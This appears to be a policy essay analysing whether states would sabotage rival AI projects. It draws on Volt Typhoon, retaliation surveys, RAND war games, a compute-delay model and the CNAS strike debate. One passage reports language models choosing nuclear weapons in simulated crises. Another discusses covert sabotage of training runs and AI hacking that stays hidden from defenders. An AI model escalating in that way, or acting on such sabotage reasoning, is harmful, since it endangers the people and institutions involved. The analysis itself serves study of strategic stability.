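In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a group of Chinese state hackers, which it named Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of infrastructure companies in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 American security agencies said the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict. China denied any involvement.

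The United States responded by removing malware from hundreds of hijacked routers, publishing advice for companies and complaining to Beijing. It did not use force. The intrusion could have led to damage, but the hackers are not known to have cut off anyone's power or water. The US response therefore does not prove that a nuclear power will tolerate sabotage of its infrastructure, and nobody knows how the United States would respond if hackers did cut off power.

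Spying and sabotage begin with many of the same steps. An intruder has to get into the network, learn how it works and avoid discovery, whether it wants to steal documents or later switch something off. Investigators who find the intruder at this stage have to guess its purpose. Volt Typhoon's targets gave them an unusually good clue, because a water company has few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want. An AI laboratory has many such secrets, so an intruder there could be stealing the model, preparing to sabotage it or keeping both options open.

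An attacker can also lose its access if the victim finds the intrusion or accidentally closes the way in by updating its software. In peacetime this is a minor setback, because the attacker can start again. In a crisis the attacker may fear that it must use its access now or lose it, and the victim may find an intruder just when it is most inclined to expect an attack.

According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the American delegation at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva took remarks by Chinese officials as an indirect admission of the intrusions. The Americans understood the intrusions as a warning about their support for Taiwan. If they were right, China got some benefit from its access without damaging anything. A state could try the same with AI infrastructure by letting a rival discover that the power supply of a large data center had been hacked. But the rival would repair the weakness,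 and it might conclude that war was closer than it had thought.

### What the public would support

American doctrine is to judge an attack mainly by its effects, but the voters who press leaders to respond may also care about the means used. In slides, the Hoover Institution (2020) describes a debate over whether an attack's effects or its means determine how people respond.

Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested this in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), a survey experiment with members of the American public. Schneider (2018) described a design with nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The attackers used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the consequences ranged from economic damage to loss of life. Each respondent read about one attack, so differences in the average answers should come from the details the researchers changed.

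In survey experiments by Kreps and Schneider, respondents were less willing to retaliate severely for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Kreps and Schneider compare this gap to a firebreak, a strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading. If the gap exists in real crises, a state that disabled a data center through its cooling controls would face less public anger than one that bombed it, even if the repairs cost the same.

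Ryan Shandler and colleagues (2022) found a narrower gap. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, they showed television reports of invented attacks on infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people. Anger explained the difference better than fear did. This suggests that the firebreak may fail when a cyberattack is lethal.

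In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin (2023) argue that an attack's secrecy affects support for retaliation more than its means or effects do. Their experiment varied the means and the damage, along with two aspects of secrecy: how certain the government was about the attacker and when it found out. Support for retaliation was generally high, and they found no evidence that it depended on the scale of the attack.

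The three teams give conflicting explanations of why people want to retaliate, but their results point to weaker support for retaliation after covert sabotage of a training run. Such sabotage would use cyber means, would probably kill nobody, and would probably leave the government unsure who did it. Each of these features reduced support for retaliation in at least one of the experiments.

However, a power plant is a poor substitute for a project that leaders believe will decide the balance of power. Voters know what a blackout is, but many would not know what their country had lost if sabotage made an AI model worse than planned. The public might therefore react more calmly than the president. None of these experiments surveyed people in China, where leaders have more control over what the public hears about an attack.

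Survey respondents also spend only a few minutes on the question. Schneider looked for evidence about officials in a series of war games that the U.S. Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016, many of whose players worked in the armed forces or government. These players were also reluctant to answer cyberattacks with military force. Schneider also reports that war games have produced no evidence that cyber operations work as signals. Players found it hard to connect an action with its effect, and they could dismiss a hack as "cheap talk". Hendrycks and Khoja want an early disruption to warn a developer that it has crossed a line, but these results suggest that the developer may not understand the warning.

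### Cyber options in a crisis

A war game puts players in the position of a government, gives them incomplete information and makes each decision affect what happens next. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano used games and surveys to test whether having cyber options makes leaders more aggressive, and summarized the results in a 2019 brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Participants handled a militarized crisis and could choose from diplomatic, economic, military and cyber responses. They mostly used cyber options to de-escalate.

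According to a review by the Institute for Defense Analyses, the brief argues that cyber operations have tended to give great powers "escalatory offramps". A leader who feels obliged to respond can order a cyberattack instead of an air strike. The United States seems to have done this in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump called off an air strike, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

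The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes similar crisis games and a survey of 800 people recruited online. Players who took China's side preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. In the survey, 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose a more aggressive response. The respondents were online volunteers reacting to one invented crisis, so the 18% is not an estimate of the risk of war.

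The argument about offramps is persuasive when the alternative to hacking is bombing, but the alternative may be doing nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a government without cyber weapons would bomb a rival's data center 5% of the time and otherwise do nothing. If each bombing carries a 9% chance of major war, the overall risk is 0.45%. With cyber weapons, the same government might bomb only 2% of the time but order cyber sabotage 40% of the time. If each act of sabotage carries a 1% chance of major war, the overall risk rises to 0.58%, even though sabotage is far safer than bombing. Whether cyber weapons make war more or less likely therefore depends on how often leaders would otherwise have done nothing.

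Doubt about who attacked slowed retaliation in war games too. The Republic of Agora (2025) reproduces a report on an exercise in which players had to stop an aggressor without starting a full-scale war. In the scenarios involving China and Russia, players held back because they were not sure who was responsible. One participant said they had to "hurry up and wait", acting forcefully while stalling for time to investigate.

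### Hacking nuclear command in a game

The Lonergans make an exception for nuclear systems, which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They ran a war game with 580 players, in which small teams led a country close to war with a nuclear-armed neighbor. The researchers varied whether a team learned that it had a way to disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether it learned that its own system might be vulnerable.

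Schneider and colleagues tested three predictions: that uncertainty about technology might frighten players into striking first, that it might make them more careful, and that players who felt certain their technology would work might attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

Teams that feared for their own command systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they were inclined to let lower-ranking officers launch them or to automate the launch. This would let their forces launch even if they lost contact with their commanders. It would also make an accidental launch easier. Teams with a cyber weapon posed the bigger danger, because confidence in it encouraged them to plan bolder attacks on the enemy's forces.

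These results suggest that a victim that discovers hackers in important military systems may not panic, which is mildly reassuring. They give more reason to worry about the attacker, because a government that trusted its secret access to a rival's data centers might believe it could stop the rival's AI cleanly, and so push harder in a crisis than it otherwise would. If the access failed, that government would have started a confrontation while relying on a capability it no longer had.

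Such findings can depend on the method. Researchers used a survey and Signal, another war game about nuclear crises, to test whether more specialized nuclear weapons make escalation more likely. The effect appeared in the survey but was weaker in the game, possibly because players had to deal with an opponent's reply. The same researchers later built Tantalus, which combines cyber, conventional and nuclear operations to study deterrence in cyberspace, as they explain in War on the Rocks. Another War on the Rocks article argues that when a game is played only once or twice, the players' reasoning is as valuable as their choices. A game played so few times is therefore better for finding arguments for war than for estimating how often leaders would accept them.

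### Games about an AI race

A few games deal directly with advanced AI. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes "Cyber Surprise", a game that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran in six sessions in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's top security advisers. In the scenario, they learned that China had built an AI system that could find and repair flaws in software. As the system repaired Chinese networks, the United States began to lose its access to them. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, and Taiwan's networks failed as a typhoon approached. The evidence pointed to China, but an out-of-control AI or a third party could also have been responsible.

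Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it vanished. Others suggested stealing the model. Several explicitly argued that they had to use their access or lose it, because they feared a lasting shift in power. Yet they had little reliable information about what the Chinese system could do or how advanced comparable American models were.

Experienced people who knew that China had nuclear weapons were still willing to consider sabotaging its AI, which counts against the claim that fear of war would rule out such an attack. But they had strong reasons to act in this scenario, since the United States was already under attack and was losing its access by the day. We cannot infer from the game how they would have treated a Chinese training run that had not yet harmed anyone.

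In another series of RAND exercises, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures exist partly to catch mistakes, so leaders who see the situation as more urgent may also check their evidence less.

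RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, that tested the American response to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. In the scenario, China spread propaganda that exploited Americans' fears about AI and their jobs, then escalated to physical attacks. Players struggled to separate genuine protest from foreign influence, hacking and sabotage, and they could not settle on a culprit in time to respond. Even a visible attack on a data center can be hard to attribute if angry citizens might have carried it out. The players found that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate, which could tempt a government to look for stronger ones.

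Breakwater, which RAND introduced in April 2026, is the game that most closely addresses whether states would sabotage a rival's AI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. Most cyber games start with an attack or a dispute over something else, whereas in Breakwater the fear of losing the AI race can itself be the motive for an attack. RAND presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they should not be used to estimate a rate of attack or a probability of war.

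Intelligence Rising is an older game in which teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown. The developers also observed that disrupting chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. This makes such disruption unattractive to an attacker, who would only delay a rival while facing a greater risk of war.

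Some researchers now run war games with language models as the players. Kenneth Payne of King's College London found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulated crises. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* reports much less escalation in a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models avoided war in the first version, and again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times and cannot say which difference from Payne's setup mattered.

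These games do not measure what human leaders would do. A language model has no country to lose, and its choices may reflect its training text or the wording of its instructions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that political leaders are very unlikely to hand such a decision to a machine. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of a House committee played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. For the same reasons, the AI agent's moves are little evidence of how Xi Jinping would act.

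The border dispute does suggest a problem with games that use human players. A designer who tells players that AGI will decide the future gives them a reason to attack, so some of the aggression in the results may come from that instruction.

### If leaders thought survival was at stake

The restraint in the incident records is the result most likely to change if leaders saw AI infrastructure as vital to national survival. Governments stayed calm after operations whose damage they could repair or live with. If they believed that an attack had ended their last chance to remain independent, they would find both the damage and the alternative to fighting intolerable. The dataset's severity scale would not reflect this difference. Its highest rating depends on deaths, so the loss of an AI project might score fairly low even if it frightened a government more than anything in the record.

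Uncertain attribution would probably also restrain leaders less. Suppose that punishing the wrong country would do nine times as much harm as punishing the right one would do good. A government that weighed only these two things would retaliate if it was more than 90% sure who was responsible. If the need to stop further sabotage made the benefit nine times larger, that threshold would fall to 50%.

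The public's milder reaction to cyberattacks might last longer, because voters may not share their leaders' view of AI. It could still fade quickly if the president explained on television what the country had lost. The overconfidence that Schneider and her colleagues found in players with cyber weapons would also be more dangerous. An attacker that thought its survival was at stake would want to believe its plan would work.

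It is uncertain whether leaders will ever see AI this way. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the technology will improve unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment will make defeat look imminent. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts regard the race as gradual and do not expect a profound strategic disadvantage soon. If that view lasts, governments will have less reason to abandon the restraint they have shown so far. The essay accepts that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this.

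The existing games are more informative about the attacker than about the victim. In RAND's exercises, players who feared a permanent shift in power became more willing to sabotage a rival or respond aggressively, which is consistent with the preventive motive. Nobody seems to have run a large experiment in which a nuclear power learns, months afterwards, that a rival secretly ruined the AI project it had staked its future on. Researchers could design one fairly easily by giving some teams firm proof that the rival was responsible and others only a strong suspicion, and by varying how much of the project could still be saved.

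## Studies of sabotage against AI projects

Even if sabotage doesn't lead to war, the attacker gains little for the risk if the victim can replace what it lost within weeks. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI laboratories have remarkably lax security, and that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to put underground easily. These are good reasons to think that an attacker could do damage, but they don't show how long the damage would last.

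Few people have tried to estimate that. One quantitative model does so for physical strikes on computing capacity, and some of its results are also relevant to less conspicuous methods.

### How the delay model works

The model calculates how much later a country would reach superintelligence if it lost many of its AI chips. It has four steps:

1. Set a target. This is the amount of "effective" computing that a developer needs for a milestone such as superintelligence. Effective computing counts better methods as well as more chips, so an algorithm that halves the calculations needed for a task doubles the effective computing of the same machines.
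2. Forecast how many chips the United States and China will have, and how they will spread them over data centers. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its share falls to 9% by the time of the attack, because the model assumes that Washington will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. Estimate how fast algorithms improve. This depends on computing capacity too, since researchers need it for experiments and, increasingly, to run AI that does research itself.
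4. Remove some of the capacity and compare the new date for reaching the target with the old one.

The model's scenarios differ in how much capacity the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply chain, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the victim pools its remaining chips.

| What the attacker destroys | Effect on the victim's schedule |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of capacity, at the largest data centers | Very little delay |
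| Chip production only | Peak delay almost ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
| Both | Peak delay not much longer, but later attacks still work |
| Both, then 90% of new capacity every month | Much longer delay |

The author suggests treating physical sabotage, as a rough guide, as a delay of one to five years. In the scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

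### Why the damage wears off

Destroying 90% of a country's AI computers would have little lasting effect on its computing capacity, because most of the computers it will use have not been built yet. Suppose a country's capacity grows two and a half times a year, from 100 units now to 250 next year and 625 the year after. If an attacker destroys 90 of the first 100 units but construction continues as planned, the country will have 535 units after two years instead of 625. Without the attack, it would have reached 535 units about two months earlier.

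If the attacker instead left the existing computers alone but cut new construction by 90%, the country would have only about 153 units after two years and would be about a year and a half behind. This is why attacks on chip production work so much better in the model. But they have to come early, because a shortage of new computers is no longer much of an obstacle once a developer has installed enough to build superintelligence.

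An early attack is also the hardest to justify, because the attacker has the least evidence that the rival's project is dangerous. The most effective form of sabotage no longer works by the time that evidence is strong.

The victim can also shift its remaining computers to research. In the model, a government may take nine-tenths of the country's surviving capacity, and of everything it builds later, and give it to the leading developer for research. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing capacity and its leading developer owns 25. The model assumes that 37% of the developer's units serve customers, which leaves about 16 for research. If an attack destroys 80 of the country's units, the government can give the developer 18 of the remaining 20, slightly more than it used for research before the attack.

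In the model, pooling the victim's remaining chips in its leading project nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip production. After a weaker attack, pooling can leave that project further ahead than it would have been without the attack. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan might therefore speed up the best American laboratory for a time, if it frightened the US government into giving that laboratory everyone else's chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will centralize its computing even without an attack, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the Americans. If China had already done so, it would gain less from pooling after an attack.

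These results depend on two generous assumptions about the victim, and the true delay could be longer if either is wrong. The first is that the victim keeps building data centers at the planned speed. Private investors and insurers would probably be reluctant to pay for new data centers after missiles had destroyed the old ones, so the government would have to replace their money. The second is that pooling works immediately and almost without waste. Engineers would need time to move projects between companies with different chips and software.

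The model also covers only computing capacity, not people, power supplies or the files that store trained AI systems. It assumes that AI will increasingly speed up its own development, so that better algorithms soon make up for missing chips. If progress requires experiments too large to run on a few surviving machines, the same attack would delay the victim longer. The figure of one to five years is therefore a rough guess, but it still seems true that an attacker gains lasting delay mainly by stopping the victim from rebuilding, which it can hardly do without continuing to attack.

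### Repeat, escalate or give up

Covert sabotage is outside the model. It would usually destroy less than a missile strike, but it has two advantages that a strike lacks.

A victim that does not know about an attack will not adapt to it. A government that has lost data centers to missiles may seize its companies' chips and move the project into protected buildings under military control. A company that blames a bug for a failed training run will not take such measures, so the attacker may keep most of the delay it causes, even if that is only a few weeks.

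A saboteur could also secretly alter the results of experiments, as the Fast16 malware altered calculations, leading researchers to drop a good idea or spend months on a bad one. This could slow the improvement in algorithms that lets a developer recover from physical damage. Missiles, by contrast, can't undo what researchers have already learned or stop experiments on the machines that survive. The sabotage would work only while the researchers trusted their results, and a laboratory that got surprising answers might well repeat the experiment on other machines.

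There is no comparable estimate yet of how much time covert sabotage would gain. Its returns would probably diminish, because each attack gives the victim a chance to find and repair the weakness it used. After a few incidents, companies might disconnect their most sensitive computers from the internet, divide up their research teams and screen employees more carefully. If the first attack delayed a project by three months and each later one gained two-thirds as much as the one before, the total delay would stay below nine months however often the attacker struck.

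A nine-month delay might be enough for a state that is close behind to catch up. According to the research organization Epoch AI, China's best models were only months behind America's in September 2026. But China has far fewer chips, so it could catch up during the delay and then fall behind again.

A frightened government that has already used its covert options can repeat them with less effect, escalate or give up. Suppose its leaders are 80% sure that the rival will gain decisive power, and that domination and major war have the earlier illustrative values of 60 and 100. Under the attacker's inequality, a covert attack that averts 2% of the loss is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 1% chance of war (0.8 × 0.02 × 60 = 0.96). A bombing campaign that averts half the loss would be worthwhile if it added less than a 24% chance of war.

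An attacker might be strongly tempted to escalate, but the delay model's author conservatively estimates that it would need to hit several dozen targets, some of them with several buildings or power connections. A government that bombed dozens of sites on the mainland of a nuclear power could hardly call the attack limited, and the chance of war could easily exceed 24%. The author thinks such an attack would be almost infeasible for China, which would have to hit more targets than the United States would, with armed forces less able to fight far from home. China also depends on chips from the supply chain it would be attacking, and an American counterattack on its data centers could leave it further behind than when it started.

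So the fairly safe options seem to gain little time, and any that gain years would probably start a war. A well-timed covert attack on a rival with a small lead may be an exception.

A weaker state that gave up might try to copy the stronger one's model, invest in its own chips or propose an agreement to slow down. Its leaders might also decide that AI was less important than their advisers had claimed, which would spare them the choice. A state that gained time by bombing might find the delay less useful than it had hoped, because the rival would spend it preparing for the next attack, with more secrecy and less patience for safety research. The rival would also be less inclined to treat the attacker generously if it won.

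### Defenses that leave only missiles

Better security against hacking may lead a determined rival to choose another kind of attack. If a data center becomes almost impossible to hack but remains easy to bomb, missiles may be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja's description suggests that this could happen, because a laboratory can improve lax security in a few years with effort but can't easily move a huge, hot data center underground.

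The attacker's inequality shows which attackers would switch from a cyber campaign to a missile strike if security improved. Suppose a covert cyber campaign would avert 15% of the loss from domination, or 3% with better security, and add a 1% chance of war. A missile strike would avert 30% of the loss but add a 9% chance of war. The table gives each option's expected gain minus the expected loss from war, using the same values for domination and war as before.

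| Chance leaders give to the rival gaining decisive power | Cyber campaign, weak security | Cyber campaign, strong security | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 80% | 6.2 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

The mildly worried government would hack a poorly protected project and leave a well-protected one alone. The frightened government also prefers hacking at first, but once security improves, the missile strike becomes its best option. In this case, better security makes war more likely.

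These numbers overstate the case for missiles. The 9% chance of war is from the earlier example of an attack on one site, and the delay model suggests that destroying one site would avert much less than 30% of the loss. If leaders thought the strike added a 14% chance of war, even the frightened government would slightly prefer hacking the protected project. The switch to missiles is therefore possible but far from certain.

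Laboratories would do better to choose defenses that work against every weapon than to stay easy to hack so that rivals don't bomb them. Weak security also lets criminals and foreign spies steal models. Strong passwords and staff screening don't stop a missile, but spare computers at several sites reduce what an attacker gains from either hacking or bombing. They also help the victim replace what it has lost faster, and the speed of replacement is what matters most in the delay model.

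*Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to expect both better defenses and more sabotage. It defines racing as putting speed ahead of other goals, and notes that a racing state prioritizes both avoiding delays of its own and slowing its competitors. The United States and China could therefore each protect their own projects while looking for ways to disrupt the other's. Each improvement in one country's security would leave the other with fewer covert ways to do this.

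### Hacking with the help of AI

AI that is good at hacking could change how long covert sabotage delays an AI project. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* identifies finding and exploiting cyber vulnerabilities as the area where AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. It also notes that cyberattacks have never disabled an adversary's whole society, even in the war in Ukraine.

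Such AI would loosen the trade-offs in Maschmeyer's trilemma. It would also make repeated sabotage easier, because an attacker who lost access could find another way in sooner.

Defenders can use AI too. A company can have AI examine its software before release with full access to the code, while an outsider usually has to work from what it can see or steal. The company can also have AI monitor its networks continuously for unusual behavior. In the long run, AI could help defenders more than attackers, since defenders have to repair each flaw only once.

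The state with the strongest motive for sabotage is the one that is behind in AI. If China feared that an American laboratory was about to build superintelligence, its hackers would have to beat defenses designed with better AI than their own. Better hacking tools would therefore help the leading state most, even though it has less need for sabotage. The weaker state could reduce this disadvantage by stealing the leader's model or by attacking before the gap became too wide, which gives it another reason to act early.

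Better defenses at the laboratory would not protect everything it relies on. Its electric utility may use decades-old equipment that is hard to update without interrupting the supply. AI that finds flaws faster than the utility can repair them would help an attacker, at least for some years. But a power cut is very visible. AI might therefore make overt disruption easier and hidden sabotage of training harder, which would push attackers toward the kind of attack more likely to provoke a response.

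Tests in which an AI model breaks into a practice network show only that it can find a way in. To sabotage an AI project quietly, the model would also have to stay hidden for weeks or months from experienced staff with capable AI of their own, understand how the research works, and do damage that looked like an ordinary mistake. A good test would need real defenders and enough time for them to become suspicious.

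In RAND's "Cyber Surprise" game, players felt pressure to use their access to Chinese networks before China's AI closed it off. Governments that expect AI to remove their covert options soon may use them on weaker evidence than they would otherwise accept.

### Attacking too early

A government can time its sabotage well only if it knows how far its rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was about to build superintelligence, which could start a war over a harmless project. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late to act.

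Chips and data centers are relatively easy to count, but they may be a poor guide to AI progress, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much as hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

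Rapid progress makes the problem worse because intelligence agencies may not have time to confirm a breakthrough that takes only weeks. A fearful government would then have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking on the evidence it has. Work at many laboratories is also harder to follow than a single national project. Spying can itself look threatening, because an agent sent to check a laboratory's progress could also steal secrets that help his own country get ahead.

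Governments may add to the confusion on purpose. CSIS expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, partly to avoid a premature clash with the United States. This may work if the Americans underestimate China. But if they know that China hides its progress, they may distrust signs that a Chinese project is unremarkable, and China would have trouble convincing them even when those signs were accurate.

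AI Frontiers also warns of a spiral in which each side wants to attack because it expects the other to. In a simple model, the danger depends heavily on how strongly each side reacts to that fear. Suppose each government has a 5% chance of attacking for its own reasons, and adds half of whatever chance it thinks its rival has of attacking. If both judge each other correctly, each ends up with a 10% chance of attacking (5% plus half of 10%). If they add nine-tenths instead of half, each ends up with a 50% chance (5% plus nine-tenths of 50%), even though their own reasons for attacking haven't changed.

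The fear of being hit first fits nuclear weapons better than data centers. Destroying an enemy's missiles first may save a state's own cities, but destroying the enemy's data centers leaves its missiles and hackers able to attack data centers in return. Striking data centers first therefore gives little protection, unless the rival's AI would itself carry out the attack. Fear of losing the AI race seems more likely to cause a premature attack than fear of being hit first.

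RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also worried about misperception in their critique of MAIM. Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they warned each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They considered this the proposal's worst feature.

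A defender of MAIM can reply that the danger comes from the race itself. Rivals that fear superintelligence will spy on each other and consider sabotage with or without a doctrine. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard mutual sabotage as a natural result of the race, and they argue that governments have to manage it by communicating and by learning to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. On this view, dropping the doctrine would remove some of the safeguards without reducing the fear.

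The reply is right that governments can suspect each other without a doctrine. But preparation can make an attack more likely, because a government with a plan, trained staff and access to its rival's networks can act within hours, before anyone has checked the evidence. If it has also promised to respond at a certain point, it may be embarrassed to back down. Whether MAIM reduces or adds to the danger depends on whether better communication lowers the risk more than this readiness to attack raises it.

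The race may not be inevitable either. *Against racing to AGI* presents the view it opposes as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The points only rank the outcomes by each state's preference.

According to the paper, these are not the real preferences, because racing brings risks to the winner too, including preventive war. Suppose these risks lower the payoff of racing by 1.5 points for every state that races. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 a state gets when both hold back. But if the rival races, racing still gives 0.5 and holding back gives nothing. Each state should now hold back if it is confident that the other will, and race if it isn't. MAIM is meant to improve this situation by reducing the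 payoff of racing further. Reassurance would be meant to make each state more confident that the other will hold back.

### Plans to stop China from reaching AGI first

Some Americans are already considering what to do if the reassurance fails. A CNAS report published on 27 August 2026 assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what Washington and Beijing would then do. It considers four phases, from a race that neither country has won to a world in which both have AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration.

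Stokes discusses theft, sabotage, cyberattacks and military strikes as ways to deal with a Chinese lead in AI. He thinks reverse engineering or stealing China's technology would be legally and morally justified because China has allegedly stolen so much from American companies, but notes that the U.S. government has not been organized to spy for technological secrets in decades. Insiders or hackers could carry out sabotage. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his judgment that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missile and bomb attacks would be the most dangerous option.

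The report's recommendations are less aggressive than that headline suggests. Besides the scenario exercise on intervention, CNAS advises the government to track the resources and performance thresholds that would show how close China was to AGI. Stokes does, however, want the government to consider strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has finished it. Agencies would have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event the following week, Stokes said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

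An exercise would at least force officials to decide in advance what counts as good evidence. It might show that nobody could tell in time whether China was close, or that strikes would gain only a few months. It might also make an extreme option more familiar to the people who would decide whether to use it.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centers because of how China might use them. His criticism applies most to the preventive strikes, which would come when the evidence was weakest. The report partly supports him by arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. If China would still need years to turn AGI into military power, the United States could wait to see what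 China did with it.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, compares talk of striking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It stresses that CNAS, an American think tank, has close ties to the US government and that its ideas could become official policy through the "revolving door". The newspaper has an obvious interest in making CNAS sound dangerous, and an angry editorial is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. Still, Chinese planners might reasonably take the CNAS report as a hint of American intentions, even though one analyst at a private organization wrote it.

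Chinese officials could also apply Stokes's reasoning to the United States. Stokes writes of sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", and the United States leads for now. If a cyberattack might not provoke major retaliation from China, Chinese officials may hope for the same restraint from Washington.

### Restraint and resilience

Researchers at RAND have proposed two strategies that rely less on threats. One is Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", described in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. It also includes good intelligence about the rival's progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a society that can withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. A developer would hide and disperse parts of its infrastructure, defend it actively and keep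 spare capacity.

Mazarr objects to MAIM's reliance on preemption. He argues that the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because each could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither gained by striking. Resilient AI infrastructure would be closer to that situation, because an attacker could not expect to cripple the project and escape the consequences.

He admits that promises alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other so little. Promises would probably work better against missiles than against covert sabotage, where the victim could easily miss a broken promise or wrongly suspect one. A ban on physical attacks would therefore be easier to keep and to check than a ban on all sabotage.

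Frelinger and Mueller say their plan, "AGI Rideout", is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Besides resilient AI infrastructure, they want the United States to develop defenses against new weapons that a rival might build with AI. A country that can defend itself without having the best AI has less to fear from losing the race. Such defenses therefore lower *L*, the loss its government expects from a rival's success, and weaken its motive for a preventive attack.

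Hendrycks and Khoja would probably object to both plans because a well-protected American project would be harder to stop, even if it was about to lose control of its AI. Beijing might also see large investments and protected data centers as preparations for a race that nobody could interrupt, and doubt that the promise of restraint would survive an American victory. If so, better protection in the United States would lower *s* for a Chinese attacker but raise *q*, its belief that the Americans were about to gain decisive power.

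The objection is weaker if both countries become more resilient and better defended. China would then have less reason to fear an American lead, and each government would have more time to check a worrying report before acting on it. Spare capacity and backups would also help after an earthquake or a software failure, so governments can justify them without first agreeing on how close superintelligence is.
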